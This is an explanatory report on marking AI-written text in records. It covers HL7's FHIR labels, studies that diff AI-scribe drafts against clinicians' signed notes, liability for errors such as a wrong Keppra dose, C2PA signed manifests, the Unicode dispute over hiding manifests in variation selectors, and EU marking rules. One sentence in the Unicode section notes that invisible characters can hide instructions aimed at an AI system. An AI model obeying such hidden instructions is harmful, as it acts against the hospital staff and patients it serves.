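HL7 discloses the use of AI in writing the guide by adding "various LLM tools used and controlled by the above contributors" after the list of contributors, but it doesn't indicate which passages the tools helped to write.

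### Status and adoption

There is no sign that HL7 has formally published the guide. It put version 1.0.0-ballot to a vote in January 2026, and according to the HL7 page for that version, no official version exists yet. The working build from November 2026 has the heading "1.0.0 - STU 1". STU stands for Standard for Trial Use, a stage at which HL7 publishes a specification for people to implement while it may still change. The same page has a notice that the build is "not an authorized publication", but every working build has that notice, so it isn't conclusive. In August the group was still aiming for STU 1 publication and hadn't ruled out another ballot.

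The most important change since the ballot is that the label is now mandatory. In the ballot version, a system could use a label, Provenance or both. HL7 also changed what the label means. A label on a resource originally covered the whole resource, but it now means that AI influenced at least some part of it. This makes the label easier to apply correctly but less informative. According to HL7's list of changes, the new version also has an extension for recording an AI system's level of certainty in its inference.

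Few organizations have tried the guide so far. HL7 runs connectathons, events where developers test whether their systems work together. The *Connectathon 40 Track Report* (2025) reports that at the September 2025 event, one system labelled data that AI had changed and another recognised the labels. The AI transparency track there had at least nine attendees. CHAI (2026) reports that participants at the January 2026 event reviewed the guide and developed a complete example. These tests show that the format works between cooperating developers, but getting a hospital's existing systems to preserve the labels is much harder.

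The August meeting discussed one live use, Sussdorff's, in two German practices with about ten doctors. His software transcribes speech, removes identifying details, and asks a language model to propose FHIR resources. A doctor approves them before the software saves them with Provenance. He said an AI agent needed about an hour to connect the guide to his product, followed by a day of implementation. At the time of the meeting, the system recorded Provenance but not the AIAST label that is now mandatory. Moehrke argued for labels and persuaded Sussdorff to open a ticket to add them, so that an "AI assisted" marker could appear beside each affected field. Doctors could click the marker to see the full Provenance.

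No regulator appears to require the guide. Its contributors include staff from the US agencies CMS, which runs Medicare, and NIST, which sets technical standards, but US rules on AI in medical software have recently become looser. From January 2025, certified record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including who built it and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services dropped this requirement in a rule called HTI-5, finalized on 26 October 2026. Even the old requirement didn't oblige anyone to mark records the tool had helped to write.

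## AI-drafted clinic notes at UC Irvine and who answers for them

Even without an AIAST label, a hospital can identify which words of a note came from an AI scribe if it keeps the scribe's draft. Clinics at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) began piloting commercial scribes in late 2023, and their record system stores the drafts in its audit trail. UCI researchers have compared tens of thousands of draft sections with the versions clinicians finalized.

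### How a diff finds the edits

In programming, a diff is a tool that compares two versions of a text. Guo and colleagues, whose study supplied the Keppra correction, used the Myers diff, which Eugene Myers published in 1986. The algorithm finds the shortest list of deletions and insertions that turns one version into the other.

The draft of the example note has eight words ("Keppra one pump BID. Follow-up in three months."), and so does the signed note. The position (3, 1) means that the algorithm has processed three words of the draft and one word of the signed note. If the next word is the same in both versions, the algorithm keeps it without counting an edit. Deleting a draft word or inserting a new one counts as one edit. The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, until it reaches the end of both versions at (8, 8).

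| Edits | Positions reached | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | Keeps "Keppra" |
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Deletes "one" or inserts "500"; the next words differ |
| 2 | (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) | The next words still differ |
| 3 | (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4) | The next words still differ |
| 4 | (3, 3), then (8, 8) | "BID." matches, and so does every word after it |

The result is that the clinician deleted "one" and "pump", inserted "500" and "mg", and left six words alone. Most programs then merge neighboring deletions and insertions into a replacement. In general, the number of edits is

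$$D = N + M - 2L$$

where N and M are the lengths of the two versions and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Here D = 8 + 8 − 12 = 4.

A diff can also credit the clinician with the scribe's words. Suppose the clinician corrects the dose and also moves the follow-up sentence to the top. The longest shared sequence is now the four words of the follow-up sentence, so the formula gives D = 8. The diff shows that the clinician deleted the whole Keppra line and wrote a new one, including the unchanged words "Keppra" and "BID". This probably happens often in real notes, because Guo and colleagues found that clinicians frequently reorganize drafts, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet lists or moving social history to its own section.

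Matching sentences before comparing words can cause a similar problem. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of sentences for similarity and treated a pair as one edited sentence only if it scored at least 75. Otherwise they counted one sentence as dropped and the other as newly inserted. One common measure doubles the number of characters that two sentences share in order and takes the result as a percentage of their combined length. The two Keppra lines share 14 characters out of 20 and 18, so they would score 74 on that measure, below the cutoff, and the clinician would get credit for the whole sentence.

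A diff shows which words differ between two stored versions of a note, but not whether the clinician read the words that stayed the same. It also can't detect something missing from both versions. If the patient mentioned a rash, the scribe left it out, and the clinician didn't notice, the signed note would omit the rash too and the diff wouldn't show the omission.

### What the clinicians changed

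Guo and colleagues sampled 200 notes from September 2024 to August 2025, written by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties using AI scribes from two vendors. They compared the draft and final versions of 314 sections in these notes and found 1,804 word-level edits (556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements), or about nine per note.

Eight coders then labelled 713 edit units by subject. A unit was the smallest run of sentences that contained an edit. The Keppra sentence would be one unit with a medication label. Procedures, tests and lab orders were the most common subject, at 40.0% of units, followed by symptoms (30.3%), medications (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). A unit could have several labels, so the percentages overlap.

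The coders often disagreed about the labels. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.568, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.568 means they agreed about 78% of the time. The top of the subject ranking is probably sound, but another team could easily get somewhat different percentages.

Many of the edits changed text that was already right. One clinician added detail by changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", and another changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". The share of edits that concern medications therefore doesn't show how often the scribe got a medication wrong.

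In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 UCI clinicians why they edit AI-drafted notes. Some described serious mistakes, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Others edited to add specialist detail, meet billing rules or cut text that read like a transcript. The 30 came from a pool of 99 frequent users and informatics champions at one institution, so clinicians who gave up on the AI scribe are probably underrepresented.

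Some clinicians now also describe exam findings aloud or summarize the plan at the end of the visit so that the scribe will record them. A diff would attribute the resulting sentences to the scribe, although the clinician had practically dictated them.

Several interviewed clinicians edited to sound less certain. One learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Zhou and colleagues looked for this habit in 62,811 pairs of sections, using a list of 536 hedging terms such as "likely" and "maybe". In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections where there had been none and removed all of it from 3,135.

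The evidence for a shift toward caution is weaker than those counts suggest. The number of hedging terms in the reworded passages rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the passages also became 43% longer on average, so hedges were barely more common per word. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, which clearly changes how certain a diagnosis sounds. But the list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", and replacing one with the other, which clinicians also did 71 times, doesn't necessarily have that effect.

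### Drafts that nobody changed

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes with edits, so their study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. A pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024 gives some idea. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

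The scribe's vendor calculated these figures, and technical problems limited them to 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. The 31 physicians were volunteers who had agreed to rate some of the drafts, so they may have been more careful than most.

UCI clinicians varied similarly. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted the lay and clinical terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 175 were moderate editors, who left the terms unchanged in 5.5% of their sections. Four clinicians left them unchanged in every section. The count covers only terms in a dictionary, so any of those four could have corrected a dose without the researchers counting it.

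Edits don't reliably show how much of a note the clinician read. A clinician may read a good draft in full and change nothing, or may edit a note after looking only at the medications.

The risk depends on how often drafts contain dangerous errors. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot rated 356 drafts and found an error with the potential for serious harm in 19 of them (5.3%). If unedited notes had such errors at the same rate, physicians would have signed about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes unedited with such an error in them. The real number is probably lower, because a physician who notices a serious error will normally fix it.

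Other studies find far more errors, partly because they count differently. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third broke ties. By this standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, checked a sample of 33 confirmed errors and upheld 32. But the reviewing models confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained an error.

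Some of the errors that Fox and colleagues found would be very hard for a later reader to spot. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe still produced a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. If a clinician signed that section unchanged, the next doctor would have no reason to doubt it.

Review helps when it happens. According to *For the record*, a 2026 literature review, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. They were also the most common type of error in the UC Davis pilot, appearing in 18% of the rated drafts.

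Hospitals have little direct evidence of whether a clinician reviewed a note. At the University of California, San Francisco, about 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, but the hospital has no technical way to confirm that they read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, doubts that he would be fully attentive to a fiftieth draft after 49 perfect ones.

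Record systems log how long a note is open, but clinicians may leave the window open while doing something else. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers instead sat in on 169 consultations in Singapore and timed the documentation. Clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes per consultation on documentation with the scribe, compared with 5.3 minutes without it. The 4.5 minutes included generating the draft, reviewing it, editing it and copying it into the record, but the observers didn't time these steps separately.

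### Notes were never all typed by the doctor

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania Health System who tried an ambient scribe. Even before the trial, over a nine-month period, they typed an average of only 11.2% of the characters in their notes. With the scribe, they typed 7.9%.

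The other 89% of the earlier notes included dictation, pasted text and text from other tools. Dictation is still the clinician's own wording, but a pasted paragraph might be a colleague's. Notes grew by about a fifth with the scribe, so typing fell only slightly, from roughly 22,700 characters a week to 19,300. Clinicians wouldn't have typed most of the text that the scribe added or replaced.

This limits what comparing draft and final versions can show about human authorship. Clinicians at UCI inserted 165,939 sentences into the sections that Zhou and colleagues studied. Some may have come from templates or old notes. If a doctor pastes a sentence that a scribe wrote for an earlier visit, the comparison counts it as the doctor's insertion. To trace it, the hospital would also have to search the patient's earlier notes and their drafts.

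Copied mistakes can also spread beyond the notes to treatment decisions, bills and legal documents, according to *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026). By then, the only trace of the scribe may be in the draft from a visit, and nobody may think to check it.

### Telling patients and colleagues

Clinicians have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because people tend to think less of doctors who use it. In a 2025 experiment, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. When the description mentioned AI for administrative work, the use closest to a scribe, average ratings fell from 3.88 to 3.66 for trustworthiness and from 3.61 to 3.32 for willingness to make an appointment. Using AI for diagnosis or treatment also lowered the ratings, and the differences between the three uses weren't statistically significant.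 *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) found a similar penalty among 1,030 people who read fictional advertisements for family doctors. The effect was stronger among younger participants.

Clinicians also rate their peers as less skilled when they use AI to make decisions. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), 276 practicing clinicians rated a physician's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main decision-making tool. None of these descriptions fits an AI scribe, which drafts a record that the physician is supposed to verify.

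These participants rated a doctor from a short description, so the experiments don't show how much they would trust a sentence labelled as AI-written in a note. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) has a better design for that question. It used replies to patients' messages, some written by AI and some by people. Each reply was labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled, and some labels were false. This separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label. A version with clinic notes could test whether readers would distrust "Keppra 500 mg BID" more if it were labelled as AI-written.

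Patients who have had a visit with an AI scribe seem less worried. Tan and colleagues report that none of 39 patients surveyed in Singapore expressed discomfort with the scribe. But hospital staff asked the questions face to face, right after the visit, and physicians could exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis.

### Who answers for an error

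The clinician who signs a note is legally responsible for its accuracy, while the vendor controls the scribe's design and updates. According to *Unseen Risks*, this often makes it unclear who is accountable for errors. Clinics that use scribes tend to emphasize the responsibility of the clinician who signs. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a report from a cardiology clinic, holds clinicians fully responsible for whatever they sign, even though the clinic's scribe once changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care.

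Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review every record it produces and to tell patients they use it. Medical Economics reports that some health care attorneys think the law covers any note produced with AI help. A clinician accused of skipping the review could point to edits as evidence of having read at least part of the draft, but one who read it carefully and found nothing to change would not have that evidence.

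An error less obvious than "plantenzorg" shows who might be blamed. Suppose the doctor says "500 mg" and the scribe writes "Keppra 1,500 mg BID". Some people do take that dose, so it doesn't look wrong. The clinician signs the note, and the patient takes three times the intended amount, becomes drowsy and falls.

In a US malpractice case, the patient would generally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Signing a wrong dose without checking it would be strong evidence against the clinician. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it could also be at fault for ignoring earlier problems with the scribe. The patient could try to sue the vendor over a defective product. The vendor would probably reply that the clinician's review was supposed to catch such errors, and its contract with the hospital might limit what it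 has to pay.

The AI draft would be important evidence, but it might not settle who made the mistake:

| Doctor said | AI draft | Signed note | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 1,500 mg | 1,500 mg | The scribe, and the clinician missed it |
| 1,500 mg | 1,500 mg | 1,500 mg | The doctor misspoke, and then missed it |
| 500 mg | 500 mg | 1,500 mg | Someone changed the dose after drafting |

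In the last case, the draft shows that the vendor was not at fault. The first two cases can't be told apart without a recording of the visit, and the scribe in the Singapore study doesn't store one.

A saved draft can both help and hurt the clinician. It shows that the wrong dose was there before the clinician touched the note, which could shift some of the blame to the vendor, but also that the clinician signed the note without correcting it. If the hospital has deleted the draft, the clinician looks like the sole author.

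An archive like UCI's, taken as a whole, creates a legal risk for the hospital because it can reveal that a few clinicians hardly ever edit their drafts or that the scribe often gets doses wrong. If the hospital never looked, or looked and did nothing, a patient's lawyer could argue that it should have known about the problem. The archive would support the hospital's defense if the hospital had used the drafts to retrain clinicians or to press the vendor for a fix. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

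The time of each edit matters as well. Changing "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" on the evening of the visit is an ordinary edit. The same change a year later, after another doctor has diagnosed lupus, would look like an attempt to hide the clinician's original judgment. The diff is identical in both cases, so the hospital needs to store the text, date and author of every version.

Deleting drafts early is risky, because US courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. When no lawsuit is expected, each hospital still has to decide how long to keep its drafts. California police departments don't have that choice, because the state requires them to keep the AI drafts of their reports.

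## C2PA: signed statements attached to documents and plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a group of technology and media companies that publishes a standard for attaching signed statements to digital files. The standard is best known for its use with photographs and videos, but it also covers documents and plain text. PROV and HL7's guide both store information about a note outside the note's words, so the information can disappear when someone exports or copies the note. C2PA addresses this weakness by usually storing its signed statements inside the file.

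C2PA (2025) sets requirements for the file format and for the tools that write, read and check the statements. It doesn't prescribe how an organization should put those requirements into practice. A hospital that adopted the standard would still have to decide who signs a note, when they sign it, and how much detail the signed statement includes.

### Inside a manifest

A C2PA manifest is a signed bundle of statements about a file. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (30 July 2026) explains how to build manifests for AI content.

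Suppose an ambient scribe saves its draft of the example note as a PDF. The scribe's software first writes assertions, statements such as "an AI system created this file". One compulsory assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file's content. The software then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim.

A C2PA reader checks these steps in reverse. If someone changes "one pump" to "two pumps", the text no longer matches the hard binding. If the forger also updates the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger updates the claim too, it no longer matches the signature, which the forger can't replace without the private key. The hard binding skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.

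Software can embed a manifest in a PDF, image, audio or video file, or store it separately in a "sidecar" file. C2PA also supports storing manifests in outside repositories, partly because formats such as text may have no place to embed one. A hospital could keep its manifests in a repository, but someone who received a note by email would have to know where to look.

### Codes for AI and human work

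A manifest's history of a file begins with one of two actions, `c2pa.created` for a new file or `c2pa.opened` for changes to an existing one. Each action can have a code for the content's origin. The codes come from IPTC, a standards body for news media.

| Code | When C2PA uses it | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | AI made the whole thing | The scribe's draft |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | AI corrected or enhanced existing content | AI tidies a note that a clinician typed |
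| `compositeSynthetic` | The content combines several elements, at least one of them from AI | A typed note includes an AI-drafted summary |
| `humanEdits` | A person produced the content | The clinician corrects the dose |

The scribe's draft doesn't fit any of these codes perfectly. C2PA defines the first code as covering content made without existing media as a main input, but an ambient scribe works from a recording. Software can list the recording as an input, as it can with a prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information, and a recording of a medical visit would, so a clinic would probably want to list the recording without embedding it.

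Two vendors could also give similar edits different codes. In one of C2PA's examples, an AI system enhances an existing file, and the action is coded as wholly AI-made content. In another, AI removes a tree from a photograph, and the action is coded as AI-modified content. Each choice makes some sense, since the first code describes what the AI contributed and the second describes the result. But a team filtering AI text out of its training data would have to search for both.

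Software can attach an AI disclosure assertion to an action to give more detail. The assertion must include the type of model and can add the model's name, an identifier and a `humanOversightLevel`. C2PA's example sets the oversight level to `prompt_guided`, which suits a picture requested with a typed description better than it suits a scribe's draft, which is based on a conversation between two people.

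C2PA describes the oversight field as a signal of how much a person was involved in generating the content. A clinician's review happens after the content is generated, so a high oversight level on the draft wouldn't show that anyone had checked "Follow-up in three months". The verifier role in a FHIR Provenance entry is closer to what the next doctor wants to know.

### Marking paragraphs in a PDF

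C2PA calls a marked part of a file a region of interest. An action can have a `changes` field that lists the regions it affected, such as a rectangle in an image or a few seconds of audio. A tagged PDF stores its structure as a tree of sections and paragraphs, so a region can be a path through that tree. C2PA gives the example of a report with an AI-written summary:

```
"selector": { "fragment": "path=/Document/Sect[1]/P[3]" },
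"end":      { "fragment": "path=/Document/Sect[1]/P[5]" }
```

These lines mark paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. A PDF viewer that supported C2PA could highlight them.

C2PA largely avoids the problem of shifting positions that affects PROV and FHIR. A manifest describes one exact version of a file, so its positions only need to be correct for that version. The hard binding shows when a file doesn't match its manifest.

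A paragraph is too large a unit for marking the mixed Keppra line. An untagged PDF allows finer marking because, without a structure tree, C2PA identifies text by page number and a rectangle on the page. The rectangle in its example, `page=3,rect=72,600,540,750`, is six and a half inches wide and about two inches high. Software could draw a much smaller one around "500 mg" alone, although none of C2PA's text examples is that precise.

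C2PA recommends recording which regions changed but doesn't require it, because some editing tools can't track this exactly. A valid manifest may therefore show only that AI modified a note, without showing whether it rewrote the whole note or changed a single word.

### Adding the clinician's correction

When the clinician corrects the dose, the PDF changes and the scribe's hard binding no longer matches it. The clinic's software therefore adds a new manifest, which points to the draft as its parent. If each sentence is its own paragraph in the PDF, the new manifest's actions look roughly like this:

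```
"actions": [
  { "action": "c2pa.opened",
    "parameters": { "ingredients": [ "scribe-draft.pdf" ] } },
  { "action": "c2pa.edited",
    "when": "2026-11-20T10:12:00Z",
    "softwareAgent": { "name": "Clinic Record System" },
    "digitalSourceType": "humanEdits",
    "changes": [ { "region": "path=/Document/P[1]" } ] }
]
```

(The listing shortens the pointer to the draft, the code and the region.)

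The scribe's manifest stays in the file beside the new one. A reader who follows the pointer can see that AI wrote both paragraphs and a person then changed the first. The PROV graph of the example note shows the same history, but C2PA adds a signature for each step.

This depends on the clinic's software recording the edited region. C2PA's own example of a person editing AI-made content doesn't include a region, so a note marked the same way would show that someone had edited an AI draft but not which sentence they had changed.

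The old manifest contains a hash of the draft, not its wording, so nobody can recover "one pump" if the hospital has deleted the draft. If the hospital has kept it, anyone can check that the saved draft is the one the scribe signed. In a malpractice case, that would make it hard for the hospital or the vendor to pass off an altered draft as the original.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a manifest shows who signed it and that nothing has changed since. A certificate links the signing key to a name, usually a company's. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to C2PA, the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware made the manifest. So the signature on the dose correction would normally come from the company that sells the record system, not from the clinician. The extension would let a named person prove control of a digital identity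 and document their role, which is closer to what signing a medical note means.

None of this proves that the statements are true. If the clinician pastes a chatbot's sentence about side effects into the note, the record system can't detect where it came from. It may therefore record the change as `humanEdits` and sign it, and every check would pass.

Some statements in a manifest depend on the signer's word alone, even when others have better support. If a document includes a file with no manifest, for example, the signer can declare that AI made that file. C2PA also lets software prune or summarize part of a file's history. A reader of the summary has to trust the company that wrote it, because the signatures on the omitted steps are gone.

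The `when` field in the listing above comes from the record system, but C2PA also provides for time-stamps that prove a file existed at a trusted time, which may give stronger evidence of when an edit was made. If the clinician changes "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus", an independent time-stamp could show whether the edited note existed before another doctor diagnosed lupus.

A missing manifest proves nothing about who wrote a text. Anyone can remove one, and most software never adds one.

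### Hiding a manifest in plain text

Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard has three ways of attaching a manifest to text. Encypher, which describes all three, helped write this part of the standard and maintains a reference library for it, but it also sells a text-signing service and so has a commercial interest in the methods. A web page can carry the manifest or a link to it in its header. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment. A note in a record system's text box has neither a header nor comments, so C2PA hides the manifest among the characters.

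C2PA's method for plain text uses the 256 variation selectors in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. A manifest is a series of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so each possible byte has its own selector. Byte 0 becomes selector 1, byte 1 becomes selector 2, and so on. The letter C, which computers store as 67, becomes selector 68.

The software puts these characters at the end of the text, after another invisible character. The first few selectors encode "C2PATXT" so that a reader can find the manifest. The selectors don't normally appear on screen. A 5,000-byte manifest would add more than 5,000 invisible characters to the signed example note, which has 45 visible ones.

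According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another library that implements this method, the software removes the invisible block, converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFC, and hashes the result. The conversion is necessary because Unicode can store some characters in more than one way. The "é" in "Ménière's disease" can be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent, and copying text between programs can switch one for the other. After conversion, both give the same hash.

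NFC doesn't remove every invisible difference. If a program replaced the hyphen in "Follow-up" with a non-breaking hyphen, the note would look the same but its hash would change.

The table shows what happens to the signed example note when someone uses software that doesn't support C2PA:

| Action | Effect on the manifest | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole note | The manifest goes with it | Valid |
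| Change "500 mg" to "600 mg" | The manifest stays, but the hash no longer matches | Fails |
| Copy only the Keppra sentence | The manifest stays behind | No manifest found |
| Copy only the follow-up sentence and the hidden characters after it | The manifest goes with it, but its hash is for the whole note | Fails |
| Join two signed notes | The text now has two manifests | Fails |

An AIAST label can go out of date without anyone noticing, whereas a C2PA check fails as soon as anyone edits the note. A failed check shows only that something changed, and the check fails in the same way whether someone entered a wrong dose or deleted a space. If most notes failed for harmless reasons, staff would probably learn to ignore the result.

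The most serious problem is the copying of single sentences. If someone copied the Keppra sentence into a new document, it would have no manifest there and no check would fail, so it would look as if someone had typed it. A training-data team that relied on manifests would count it as unmarked text.

Doctors often join two signed notes by pasting the last visit's note into today's. Encypher's library has an error code for this, `manifest.text.multipleWrappers`. C2PA-aware software could avoid the error by removing the old manifest and listing the old note as an ingredient of the new one. It could also record which region of the old note the doctor used. But the record system would have to detect the paste, as it would with PROV or FHIR.

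According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the C2PA standard limits the invisible-character method to cases where no other embedding method is feasible.

### The dispute with Unicode

Variation selectors are also used to pick a particular form of the character before them, as the Unicode Consortium's *Variation selectors* explains. For example, a selector can make a double exclamation mark appear as plain text or as an emoji.

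The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, took up C2PA's use of the selectors in January 2026. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) called the scheme non-conformant because it breaks Unicode's rules for combining a selector with another character. They conceded that the section with those rules didn't explicitly mention conformance. They also thought C2PA's placement of the characters was unlikely to harm text search or display.

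Their broader objection is that a text with a hidden manifest is no longer plain text. Unicode's reviewers had raised a similar objection in 2025 to a proposal for two control characters that would declare the use of AI. They considered such information a form of markup, which belongs in formats like HTML and PDF, and noted that Unicode had already deprecated or abandoned several similar schemes, including invisible tags for a text's language.

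C2PA's case is mainly practical, since text often moves between systems by copy and paste, with no file to hold a manifest, and only characters in the text itself carry over. Constable and Hadley quote C2PA as saying it chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are valid Unicode characters. A C2PA representative at Unicode's January meeting maintained that the scheme did conform to the standard.

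According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), the technical committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance at length. It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, with Leonard Rosenthol as liaison officer. It also asked its members to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules.

In March, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed the clarification. Under its definitions, a selector is valid only directly after a visible character or a space, and any other selector is "misplaced". C2PA's block is an invisible formatting character followed by a run of selectors, so every selector in it would be misplaced. The paper also proposed that software display each misplaced selector as a missing glyph, the symbol (often an empty box) that appears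 when a font lacks a character, so the example note could end with thousands of boxes.

Invisible characters can hide information from a person while a computer still processes it. For instance, an attacker could hide instructions to an AI system in an ordinary-looking message. This is a risk for a hospital that uses AI to summarize notes. The obvious defense is to delete invisible characters from incoming text, but that would also delete C2PA manifests stored in those characters.

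The committee adopted a revised version of the proposal in April. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) show that the revision recommended making misplaced selectors visible, and that Davis wanted stronger wording. Earlier, stronger drafts had too many problematic edge cases. Constable replied that the security question was important, but that it was separate from C2PA's misunderstanding about conformance and more complicated.

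In July the committee went further and agreed to add notes to Unicode 18.0 about misplaced selectors, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026). Under these notes, software that interprets misplaced selectors in any way the standard doesn't authorize is not conformant. That would apply to any tool that decodes the selectors to read a C2PA manifest.

Version 18.0 of the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2026) came out on 16 September. The committee's decisions went against C2PA on conformance, but they don't establish that the published standard includes an instruction for software to display missing-glyph boxes, because the committee approved definitions and security guidance and left the final wording to its editors.

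The liaison has had no obvious effect on the scheme. C2PA gave no report at the April meeting. Constable and Hadley had criticized version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026), and version 2.4 still includes the invisible-character method. Unicode cannot stop anyone from using the method. But record systems depend on shared text software, and if that software displays or deletes the selectors, C2PA's method for plain text will be of little use.

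The legal argument for C2PA has weakened too. Part of the motivation was the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but Constable told the July meeting that the EU's code of practice doesn't accept metadata embedded in plain text and instead calls for watermarks in longer passages.

### Whether record systems could use it

It is unclear whether any hospital, court or encyclopedia uses C2PA to mark its text. C2PA's July examples are images, video, audio and a PDF report, and none is a clinic note or a court order. At Unicode's July meeting, Roozbeh Pournader reported that some users of the C2PA standard wanted to mark plain text for reasons beyond EU law, but the minutes don't identify them.

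Exported medical records look like the most promising use of C2PA. An AIAST label can vanish when a hospital turns a FHIR note into a PDF, but a C2PA manifest can be part of the PDF. The exporting software could read the AIAST labels and list the labelled sections as regions in the manifest. If a second hospital's AI then extracted the dose from the PDF, its software could read in the manifest that an AI scribe had helped write the note. The manifest would still be lost if someone printed or faxed the note.

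Courts also work largely with PDFs but often change them after filing. For example, the US federal courts' electronic filing system can add a line with the case number and filing date to the top of each page. That would break the hard binding unless the court's software added its own manifest. On Wikipedia, every edit to an article would need a new manifest, and the site already keeps a public copy of each version.

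## The EU's marking duty and watermarks in text

Hospitals, courts and software vendors can choose whether to use PROV, HL7's guide or C2PA, but the European Union now requires some marking of AI text. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026, and two of its paragraphs affect written records.

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system and market it or put it into use under their own name. Providers must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark and that people can detect it as AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

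Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use an AI system in a professional capacity. If they publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that AI was involved.

For an ambient scribe, the vendor is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own scribe is both. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

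The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes them as adopted, but its list of 23 language versions, last updated on 5 November, doesn't include Romanian.

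### Which text needs a machine-readable mark

Providers don't have to mark the output of standard editing, such as spelling correction, or output that doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines list AI translations and transcripts of conversations among the exempt outputs. AI-generated summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

An ambient scribe does both kinds of work. It turns the visit into a transcript, which is exempt, and then turns the transcript into a note, which is closer to a summary. The vendor would therefore probably have to mark the note but not the transcript. (The guidelines have no example of a clinic note, a court ruling or an encyclopedia article, so applying them to these records is a matter of inference.)

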